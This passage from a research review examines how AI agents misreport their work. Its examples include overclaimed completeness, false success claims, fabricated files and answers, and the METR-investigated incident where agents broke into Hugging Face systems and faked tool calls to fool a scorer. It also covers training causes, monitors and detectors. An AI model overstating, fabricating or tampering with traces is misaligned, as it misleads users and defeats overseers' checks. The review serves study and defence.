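The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Omissions need to count because counting only explicit claims of completeness would miss most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports. It made such claims in only 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but did not mention the gap in another 66%.

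Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file. Unread files explain most of the difference, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The false claims themselves did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to see, but the admission gave readers a reason to look further. Of the 1,702 missed defects, 993 were in incomplete reviews where the agent did not disclose the gap.

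Agents can also misdescribe a file they have read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only a faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its usual, correct form and then approved the proof. In these runs it also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the text.

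### How far to trust the 67.9%

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding. They used large sets of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce overclaims, and refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Agents probably leave work out less often on everyday tasks.

The measure of reading errs in the other direction, since a file counts as touched if the agent reads just one line of it. GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs. It had read only 57% of the lines, but the benchmark counted its review as complete because it had touched every file. It also found all three planted errors. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs.

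The 80.4% figure probably depends less on these choices than the 67.9% figure, because it measures what agents report once a gap exists. But the rates varied widely between tasks, and five tasks are too few to establish a typical rate.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of the incomplete runs. This shows that its verdicts are consistent, but not that they are correct. Where its verdicts differed, they mostly switched between omission and explicit claim, so the differences hardly affect the combined figure for the two.

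### Subagents

Some agents can start subagents, which do part of the work and send back their findings. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of using subagents with six Claude and GPT models. They added an instruction that required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
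| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled the reader | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All reviews that misled the reader | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage without improving honesty, which is a fair description of the incomplete reviews. But someone who receives a review doesn't know whether it is complete, and their chance of being misled fell by a third with subagents (the last row is calculated from the two above it). Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, with 45 misleading reviews in 100 without subagents and 48 with them.

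The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% may also reflect which reviews stayed incomplete. If subagents mostly helped complete reviews where the agent would otherwise have admitted a gap, the remaining incomplete reviews would look less honest even if no agent had changed how it reports.

Subagents add another way for a report to go wrong, because the main agent may repeat a subagent's false claim without having seen the evidence against it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (its published account of the model's tests) that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The rates Smyth and colleagues report do not show how often this happened, because they combine what the main agent read with what its subagents read.

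### Claims of success after a failed task

A database shows whether an agent issued a refund, whereas a review has no single correct end state to check against. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compares agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 recorded runs by eight models on tau2-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The database was wrong at the end of 1,730 runs.

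| Tasks | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These are shares of failed runs. Most runs succeeded, so about 6% of all runs ended with a false claim of success. Among failed runs, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

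In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also inspect and change things, so a customer whose phone still has no signal can contradict the agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* suggests that this independent check reduces false claims. That is plausible, but only one set of tasks has this check, so other differences between telecom and retail could explain the gap.

The study identified claims of success by searching closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been cancelled". People who labelled 200 of the messages agreed with the search on 91.5% of them. A failed run can still contain a true claim. If an agent cancels the right flight and reports the cancellation but forgets the refund, its report is accurate, but the customer may still get the wrong impression.

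A second dataset avoids this problem. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, the agent records either success or failure in a database when it finishes. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded nothing, as well as two agent designs that always record success. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also more than two years old, so 75.8% is a poor guide to current agents.

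### Reports from real programming sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared individual claims in 435 reports with what the agent had done and seen by then. They sampled one report per session from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between programmers and coding agents that the programmers had agreed to log in public code repositories. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or did not support, and 100 of those contained more than one.

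A report typically makes several claims, and most of them hold up. The researchers built a program to detect unfaithful claims, and its published accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they could settle were unfaithful. An unfaithful claim may be trivial, and may even be true, since an agent that asserts more than it has checked can be right by luck. However, claims that the record could not settle do not count toward the 37%, so the true share may be higher.

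To see what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories with eleven subtypes. In each case, the agent had withdrawn or corrected the claim after a user challenged it.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong repository |
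| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without having isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was part of a change that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. In the largest subtype, with 32.4% of all claims, the agent called work complete although a required part was missing. In 20.9%, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle. In 16.5%, it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final effect. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, where startup took 19 milliseconds, and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when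 the user tried it.

Most of these reports describe work the agents actually did. The agent that announced "Done" had merged the changes and run the tests, and its report would have mostly matched the trace. Its mistake was to conclude that the job was finished because the tests passed. However, these proportions come from claims that users noticed and agents conceded, and users are more likely to notice that a program hangs than that the agent's explanation for it is wrong.

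Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent response and execution time (median 5.6). Some of this effort went into finishing the work, which the user would have needed even after an honest report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions, but broken software would annoy them however the agent described it.

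### Tasks that cannot be done

In all the studies described so far, the agent could in principle have done the work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 200 tasks in which an obstacle prevented this. The tasks fall into five groups, each with a different obstacle. The figures are the shares of runs in which the agent did not tell the user about the obstacle.

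| Obstacle | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file does not work | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the information the question needs | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file will not open, but one with a similar name will | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| The agent must download a file but has no tool for it | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0% |

In the tasks with similarly named files, a run counted only if the agent also answered from the wrong file. In the download tasks, agents sometimes wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. This happened in 22% of runs where the tool was missing and 45% of runs where the file did not exist. These figures exclude runs where the file contained any hint that it was a placeholder.

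These rates are much worse than those Kaynar and colleagues found, where agents admitted failure in 78% of runs after a permission denial. The required answer format probably explains part of the gap. Many of the questions in Guo and colleagues' study asked for one option from a list or only a short piece of structured data, which leaves little room to report that a file would not open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of runs in which the agent hid the obstacle fell from 88% to 48% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 73% for Kimi K2 and from 88% to 53% for GLM-4.5.

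This matters for anyone who connects an agent to other software, because developers usually use a strict output format to keep the next program from crashing. Adding a "could not complete" field to the schema would presumably help, though the study did not test this.

An explicit instruction not to guess and to report problems also lowered the rates for the same three models, from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%. Removing the follow-up task from the download tasks made agents somewhat more likely to mention that a download had failed, but no less likely to write a fake file.

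### What developers measure themselves

Developers have begun to check the accuracy of their models' reports before release. Digital Applied (2026), a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, describes a test in which a model must summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

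That is a large improvement, but it seems hard to reconcile with OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The two tests probably measure different things. A failing test leaves an error message in the context, and the model only has to pass it on. To report an unread file, the agent has to compare what it read with what the user asked for, because there is no such message. If this is right, the difference resembles the one between loud and quiet faults in tools, and agents have become much better at reporting problems that produce a visible error.

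Anthropic's account of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, summarised in *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), describes six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models: it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This is a separate weakness from the one in OverclaimBench, where nobody told the agents to claim anything.

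OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, according to Smyth and colleagues, lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

The models in OverclaimBench now have successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones. Clearer reports are easier to check, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

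### Misreporting and intent

None of these rates measures an intention to deceive. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim so that intent plays no part in it. Guo and colleagues do use the word "deception", but their formal definition is

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

where g is the user's goal, R the final report, τ the trace, and Φ equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. Any run that looks successful from the report and unsuccessful from the trace meets it. An agent that misread an error message would too.

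They argue that agents often knew they lacked the information. In one run, an agent searched for a dose of the drug Xarelto, its log recorded "Dose found: None", and it then gave the user a specific number with a plausible explanation. The failed search was in the agent's context when it answered, so an innocent misreading is unlikely in that case. But the agent may have been producing the kind of answer the question called for, without aiming to mislead anyone.

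The strongest evidence that agents misreport their work on purpose comes from a much more unusual event. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected a scorer to read their traces and tried out ways to tamper with those traces. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls. This does not show that an agent that skips 239 proofs has the same purpose, but it does mean that a trace is good evidence only if the harness records it where the agent cannot edit it.

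### Why training might produce overclaims

The most common explanation is that training rewards work that looks finished. Suppose an agent reaches the end of a training run with the task undone. It can claim success, which earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches it, or it can admit failure, which earns a. If the grader catches false claims with probability d, claiming success pays better whenever

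1 − d > a.

If admitting failure earns nothing, a false claim pays unless the grader catches every one.

There is some direct evidence that training can reward false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a related problem in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate. Qwen-AgentWorld was simulating an agent's surroundings, not reporting on work, but it too was rewarded for appearing successful.

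Graders differ in how easily they are fooled. Yang and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a GPT-4 judge preferred persuasive but empty answers less than 1% of the time. Graders can also fail without any persuasion. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *EnvOpt* that when an agent builds training tasks automatically, the programs that check the results sometimes misjudge whether the task is done.

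Another proposed cause is that training often gives a single reward for a whole run. If the invoice agent saves the right total but falsely claims to have checked for duplicates, the reward reinforces both the correct action and the false claim. This explains how false claims can survive training, but not why they would become common, since an honest sentence in the same run would have been reinforced just as much. Smyth and colleagues concede that a single reward does not by itself favour overclaiming, and they offer no experiment comparing it with rewards for individual steps.

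The third explanation works even if the grader makes no mistakes. If training tasks are short enough that the agent always does what it reports, then "finish the work" and "report that the work is finished" earn the same reward every time, and the agent may learn either one. The difference would appear only later, on a task so long or tedious that finishing it takes a lot of work while claiming to have finished still takes little. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It fits METR's finding that models cheat most on the hardest tasks, and OverclaimBench's finding that simple sets of files rarely produced overclaims. Both findings fit a grader that accepts false reports equally well.

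Training records could show which explanation is right. They should contain false claims that earned a reward if graders are to blame, and hardly any if the cause is that claiming completion is easy. Only the developers have those records, and the one published diagnosis among these sources, OpenAI's account of o3, points to the graders.

### Rewarding an admission of failure

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's remedy was to train models on impossible tasks and reward them for admitting failure. This raises a in the inequality above. It makes sense to do this on impossible tasks, because a large reward for admitting failure on ordinary tasks would teach the agent to give up. An agent with a 30% chance of success should keep trying if admitting failure earns 0.2, but should stop if it earns 0.5.

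The remedy seems to work for obstacles like the ones in the training. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5 tasks that involved downloading a file that did not exist. It told the user about the missing file every time, and they think OpenAI's training is the likely reason. Other results are consistent with this. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of false success on tau2-bench, and in Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 usually ended its failed runs by stating that it could not give the answer.

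The remedy has not carried over to every kind of gap. GPT-5 hid the obstacle in 62.5% of the tasks with a broken reading tool. The three GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, more than the Claude models did. Smyth and colleagues take this as a sign that a narrow correction will not be enough. They may be right, but every OverclaimBench task was possible, so the result is stronger evidence that the remedy is limited than that it fails at its intended purpose. Nobody has published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without the remedy, which might have done worse.

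They recommend comparing each report with the full trace, in training as well as in tests, which would raise d instead of a. Yang and colleagues would also score the report separately from the task, but they warn that an agent penalized only for false claims can avoid penalties by claiming very little. In their example, an agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, but one of them had received only the supporting code. A good correction keeps the other six and flags the unfinished one. Withdrawing the whole list would also remove the error, but the user would no longer know what had been done. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing graders on an overstated report, an accurate one and one that hedges everything, all describing the same work. Even if a grader passes, training agents against it could be risky, because they might learn to write false claims that it misses.

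## Who notices hidden errors: users, monitors and automatic checks

Most companies rely on people to catch an agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. People notice failures that software misses, but in controlled experiments they overlooked about half or more of the wrong results. Automatic checks detect some kinds of error well but miss others almost completely.

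### Silent failures in one working system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents silent failures in a personal assistant that has run on one Mac since March 2026. The assistant connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and sends its owner the results of about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly search for links between saved notes. It has 4,286 unit tests, each covering a small piece of code, and 827 checks of its settings and behaviour. Between 9 April and 2 June, all of these missed 22 failures, which stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

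Roughly 70% were found when a person looked at the output. For example, the owner noticed that a digest seemed shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, and no programming is allowed during that time.

The 22 incidents fall into five classes:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaves differently from the one used for testing | 1 | A text tool stopped at a malformed character and took the monitoring script down for a week |
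| The code relies on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software hides an error or removes its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| The system turns bad input into false content | 4 | An error message became a news analysis |
| Somebody skips a step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the problem | 8 | A finished, tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

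The news analysis came about in five steps:

1. A malformed character interrupted the writing of a request to a model, so the request arrived incomplete.
2. The receiving software rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed the message to the channel that carried data, and the next program saved it as if it were content from the notes.
4. A second request asked a model to find connections in the saved material. The model received error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
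5. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

A three-character change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel would have stopped this chain at the third step. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible" and considers them specific to systems built on language models, though an ordinary script produced one of the four. When a model failed to write the weekly review, the script sent some leftover headings and recorded that a model had written them.

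The 70% covers only recorded incidents, which exclude problems that the tests caught at once and failures that nobody has found yet, so it does not mean that people catch 70% of all failures. It is also a rough estimate from a single system whose main user built it and knows what its output should look like. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had helped build the system and also drafted the paper, and no independent coder checked their classifications. The causal chains are better evidence than the percentages because the incident reports and the code are public.

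The automatic checks were better at preventing repeats than at catching new problems. When Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents, the checks already in place could not have fully caught any of them, though they might have given a partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. For months, 67 checks had run empty code and passed every time. This came to light when Wu broke something on purpose and a check still passed. Every new check now has to catch a deliberately injected fault.

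### People looking for planted errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, defective and failed the supplied checks in two, and defective but passed the checks in two. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

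Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They were confident even when they failed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Nearly all of them had tried to check the code:

| Stage reached | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
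| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Most of the losses came early. In 23 cases, participants only ran general checks, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. A test can only expose a defect if correct and faulty code would give different results. In one task, the agent's code calculated a customer's balance but ignored refunds, and it still gave the right answer on the supplied example. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because correct code would return a balance of zero and the agent's code would not.

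The same habit appears in professional work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that when code is hard to review, developers sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that it is correct.

After three tasks, participants learned how they had done. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Their checks were more often relevant, and they were better at recognising what the results meant. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Success also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate reflects the choice of the six defects as much as the participants' ability.

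A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came right after a task with failing checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11, though those 11 cases came from only six people. Research on automation has long found that people watch a system less closely once it seems reliable, which would explain the drop.

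### Logs, summaries and evidence links

A full log shows a reviewer what the agent did, but the useful parts are hard to find in it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by agents that browse the web. The runs averaged about 12 steps, and only about three of those contained anything needed to verify the answer. Links to sources are shorter but can lose information. If an agent filters a list of Detroit flats for students and sorts it by price, the link may open the list without the filter or the sorting.

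*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the ordinary log while the agent worked out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

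The second study compared three summaries of finished runs:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments also suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but not how well the agent carried out each step. Plausible but flawed plans also easily mislead users, according to an earlier finding cited in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026).

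In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with a highlighted log and compared this display with the ordinary log. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary log, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more right answers.

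With the new display, participants found errors faster (230 seconds on average, down from 271), but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6). The green ticks on the checklist may partly explain the higher confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it.

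HANSEL is a tool that picks out the pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the original filters and searches in place. A reviewer can then see, for example, that the agent searched the wrong city, and correct the search on that page. In a study with 14 participants, the tool reduced the time and effort people spent on tasks they completed correctly. The comparison excludes tasks they got wrong, so it does not show that they were misled less often. HANSEL also cannot point to a better source that the agent never opened, because it starts from the pages the agent visited.

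Reviewing each step as it happens might catch errors before they spread. Sabouri and colleagues built a spreadsheet agent that pauses after each important change and shows the formula and the reason for it. Sixteen people tried both this agent and an ordinary one. The researchers report that participants caught errors they would have missed in a review of the finished spreadsheet, and conclude that oversight requires taking part in the work, not just reviewing the result. That may be true, but the study was small, and the pauses use up some of the time an agent is supposed to save.

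### A monitor that checks answers against tool results

In their experiments with broken tools, Kaynar and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watch the agent. Once an error message appeared in the trace, this monitor reviewed every step and could add advice, such as trying another source, up to five times per run. When the agent submitted its answer, the answer went through four checks:

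1. *Grounding.* A program extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool result.
2. *Surface.* If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
3. *Recomputation.* For sums, averages and counts, the program repeats the calculation with the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the result differs. This happens before the grounding check can reject anything, since a correct total need not appear in any tool result.
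4. *Drift.* A model decides whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. These are the results for all four agents together, as shares of the runs with a planned fault:

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without the drift check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
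| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The monitor clearly helped overall, but it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the checks. The monitor, Sonnet 4.6, is a stronger model than any of the agents it supervised, and the weakest agents improved most, with Llama-3.1-8B going from 19% correct to 39%. Some of that improvement probably came from the stronger model's advice. The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agents took 11 steps, so a company might do better to give the whole task to the stronger model. Kaynar and colleagues did not test this.

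The grounding check flags an answer only if none of its main values appears in a tool result, so an answer with one real figure and one invented figure would pass.

### Why a total from incomplete data passes

The monitor did little about partial data, and in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault it never acted. Its step-by-step review starts only after an error, and truncated data produce no error message. The final checks compare the answer only with what the agent received, so they don't detect what is missing.

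In the invoice example, let R be the 40 invoices for October, R′ the 25 that arrived, f the sum and a the agent's answer. The recomputation check tests whether

a = f(R′),

but the accountant needs

a = f(R).

The 25 invoices add up to $38,450, which matches the agent's answer, so the answer passes. Repeating the calculation more carefully, or with a better model, would give the same result. A check can catch the error only if it uses information from outside R′.

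| Outside evidence | What it would show | What would still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of rows | The database lists 40 invoices and the agent received 25 | Forty invoices, one with the wrong amount |
| A second source, such as the monthly total in the company's ledger | $61,200 in one place and $38,450 in the other | A mistake that both sources share |
| The end state | Whether the spreadsheet exists and contains the reported total | A wrong total, saved correctly |

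The row count is probably the best first check, because it takes little work and tests directly for this fault. The count has to come from a separate query, since counting only the rows the program received will give 25 and reveal no error. Comparing the data with a second source catches more kinds of error but takes more work, and the two sources can differ for harmless reasons, such as an invoice that reached one of them a day late.

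Checking the end state works best when the task is to change something, such as issuing a refund. For the invoice total, the end state is a spreadsheet containing whatever the agent calculated, so somebody still has to know the right number.

The outside check can also fail silently. In Wu's longest incident, a backup failed for 60 days because the operating system was blocking it. The operating system also blocked the tools used to investigate, which returned empty results that were recorded as normal. A check should therefore return a row count of zero only when the database is empty, and return a different result when the query is refused.

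### Checking a report claim by claim

Yang and colleagues, who studied reports from real programming sessions, also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in those reports. It receives an agent's complete report and the record of the work that preceded it, but not the user's later complaints. It picks out the claims that can be checked, compares each with the record and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with a reason. The types of error the researchers had found in earlier reports guide these checks.

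In the baseline, the same model received the same material and a single request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

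These rates imply that FaithDetector found about 420 of roughly 480 unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms. The baseline found about 290 and raised about 80 false alarms. One report described a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference and the baseline did not.

The baseline was weak because its prompt only asked a model to name a few problems, while FaithDetector checks the report claim by claim. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the list of error types helped or whether any instruction to check every claim would have worked as well. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector.

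Some false alarms come from requiring too much proof. In one session, an agent reported that installing some packages had created the file package-lock.json. The file had not existed before, and a successful installation normally creates it, so the human annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked that the file existed.

FaithDetector cannot check for anything the record does not contain, such as the 15 missing invoices. The test also left out claims that the record could neither confirm nor refute, so the 87% does not apply to them.

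### Classifiers that look at wording

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested a method that needs much less computation, using recorded customer-service runs. A program lists the words and two-word phrases in an agent's closing message, giving more weight to those that are frequent in that message but rare in others. A statistical model then learns which of them tend to accompany false claims of success and which real ones. Checking a run takes about a millisecond.

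| What was new in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the individual runs | 0.94 |
| The model family (average of eight) | 0.91 |
| The tasks | 0.83 |
| The domain (trained on airline and tested on retail, or the reverse) | 0.67 |

The classifier's 0.91 on unseen model families is encouraging because companies change models often, but that test reused tasks from the training data. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise tasks that many agents fail, which would explain why it did worse on new tasks. It also depends on the vocabulary of one business. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from a new domain, a simpler version reached 0.79 to 0.83.

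For the personal-app tasks in AppWorld, the classifier used the sequence of tool calls instead of words, and scored 0.86 on unseen model families and 0.95 on unseen tasks. These scores are less useful than they look because the AppWorld data contained only failed runs. The classifier was therefore separating false claims of success from admitted failures, a distinction already recorded in the agent's own status entry.

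When the customer-service classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were right. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compares this with 13% for the best model judge. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because its figures are consistent only with a sample in which nearly half of the runs were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's data. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of such a sample could have caught only about 21% of the false successes. The judge still did clearly worse on AUROC (0.64), which does not depend on the share of false successes.

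A classifier that looks only at wording can detect that a message resembles those from past false successes, but not whether a refund exists, since "your refund has been processed" reads the same either way. In the study, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of classifiers and model judges in about 20% to 25% of cases. The study recommends using the classifier only to choose which runs to review, and checking the end state directly where mistakes have serious consequences.

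### What false alarms cost

An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor only asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. If a rejection blocks the answer, users lose almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. If it just makes the agent check again, as in the final version, a false alarm leads to one more attempt, although the agent may still abandon a correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate was 6.9 percentage points lower with the full monitor, but its rate of correct answers was also 5.7 points lower.

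When alarms go to a person, the question is how many to send. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer-service runs like those in the classifier's test, a review costs $10, and catching a false success saves $50:

| Runs flagged | False successes among them | Savings minus review costs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | $1,300 |
| 100 | 50 | $1,500 |
| 200 | 62 | $1,100 |

Reviewing the second 50 flags finds 14 more real cases and is worth the cost. Reviewing the next 100 finds only 12 more and costs more than it saves. If a false success cost the company $500 instead, reviewing all 200 would be the best of the three choices. A company therefore cannot choose its alarm threshold from a single accuracy figure.

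The table's figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every false success, and the experiments with people make that doubtful. A flag does give the reviewer a reason to look harder, but half of the flags at the 10% setting are wrong, and a reviewer who keeps finding nothing may stop looking closely. Silencing alarms is also risky. During a nine-hour outage of Wu's assistant, a filter meant to silence alerts at night also blocked the emergency channel.

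An alarm would be more useful if it came with evidence. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where their checks had exposed it. When they missed a defect, it was mostly because they hadn't run the test that would have revealed it. A message such as "the database lists 40 invoices, and the agent received 25" would give reviewers the result of such a test, which they could confirm in a few seconds.

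## How failure tests compare with benchmark scores

A company choosing an agent usually has only a benchmark's success rate to go by, often from a single run of each task. Several research teams now run every task many times to measure how much that rate leaves out.

### What one success rate hides

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

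1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the chance of succeeding every time is

pᵏ.

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k, each averaged over a benchmark's tasks. If an agent has a 0.8 probability of success on each independent attempt at a task, its probability of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 0.9997, but its probability of succeeding in all five is only 0.33. Pass@k suits a programmer who has good tests and can run the agent five times and keep a version that passes. A shop whose agent issues refunds needs pass^k because it can't discard the failed attempts.

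Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ_t (2p_t − 1)².

Here T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs of task t that succeed. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always passes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. A task with p_t = 0.8 adds 0.6², or 0.36.

| Constructed agent | Success rate | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Outcome consistency |
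|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Always solves eight tasks in ten, never the other two | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Never solves anything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

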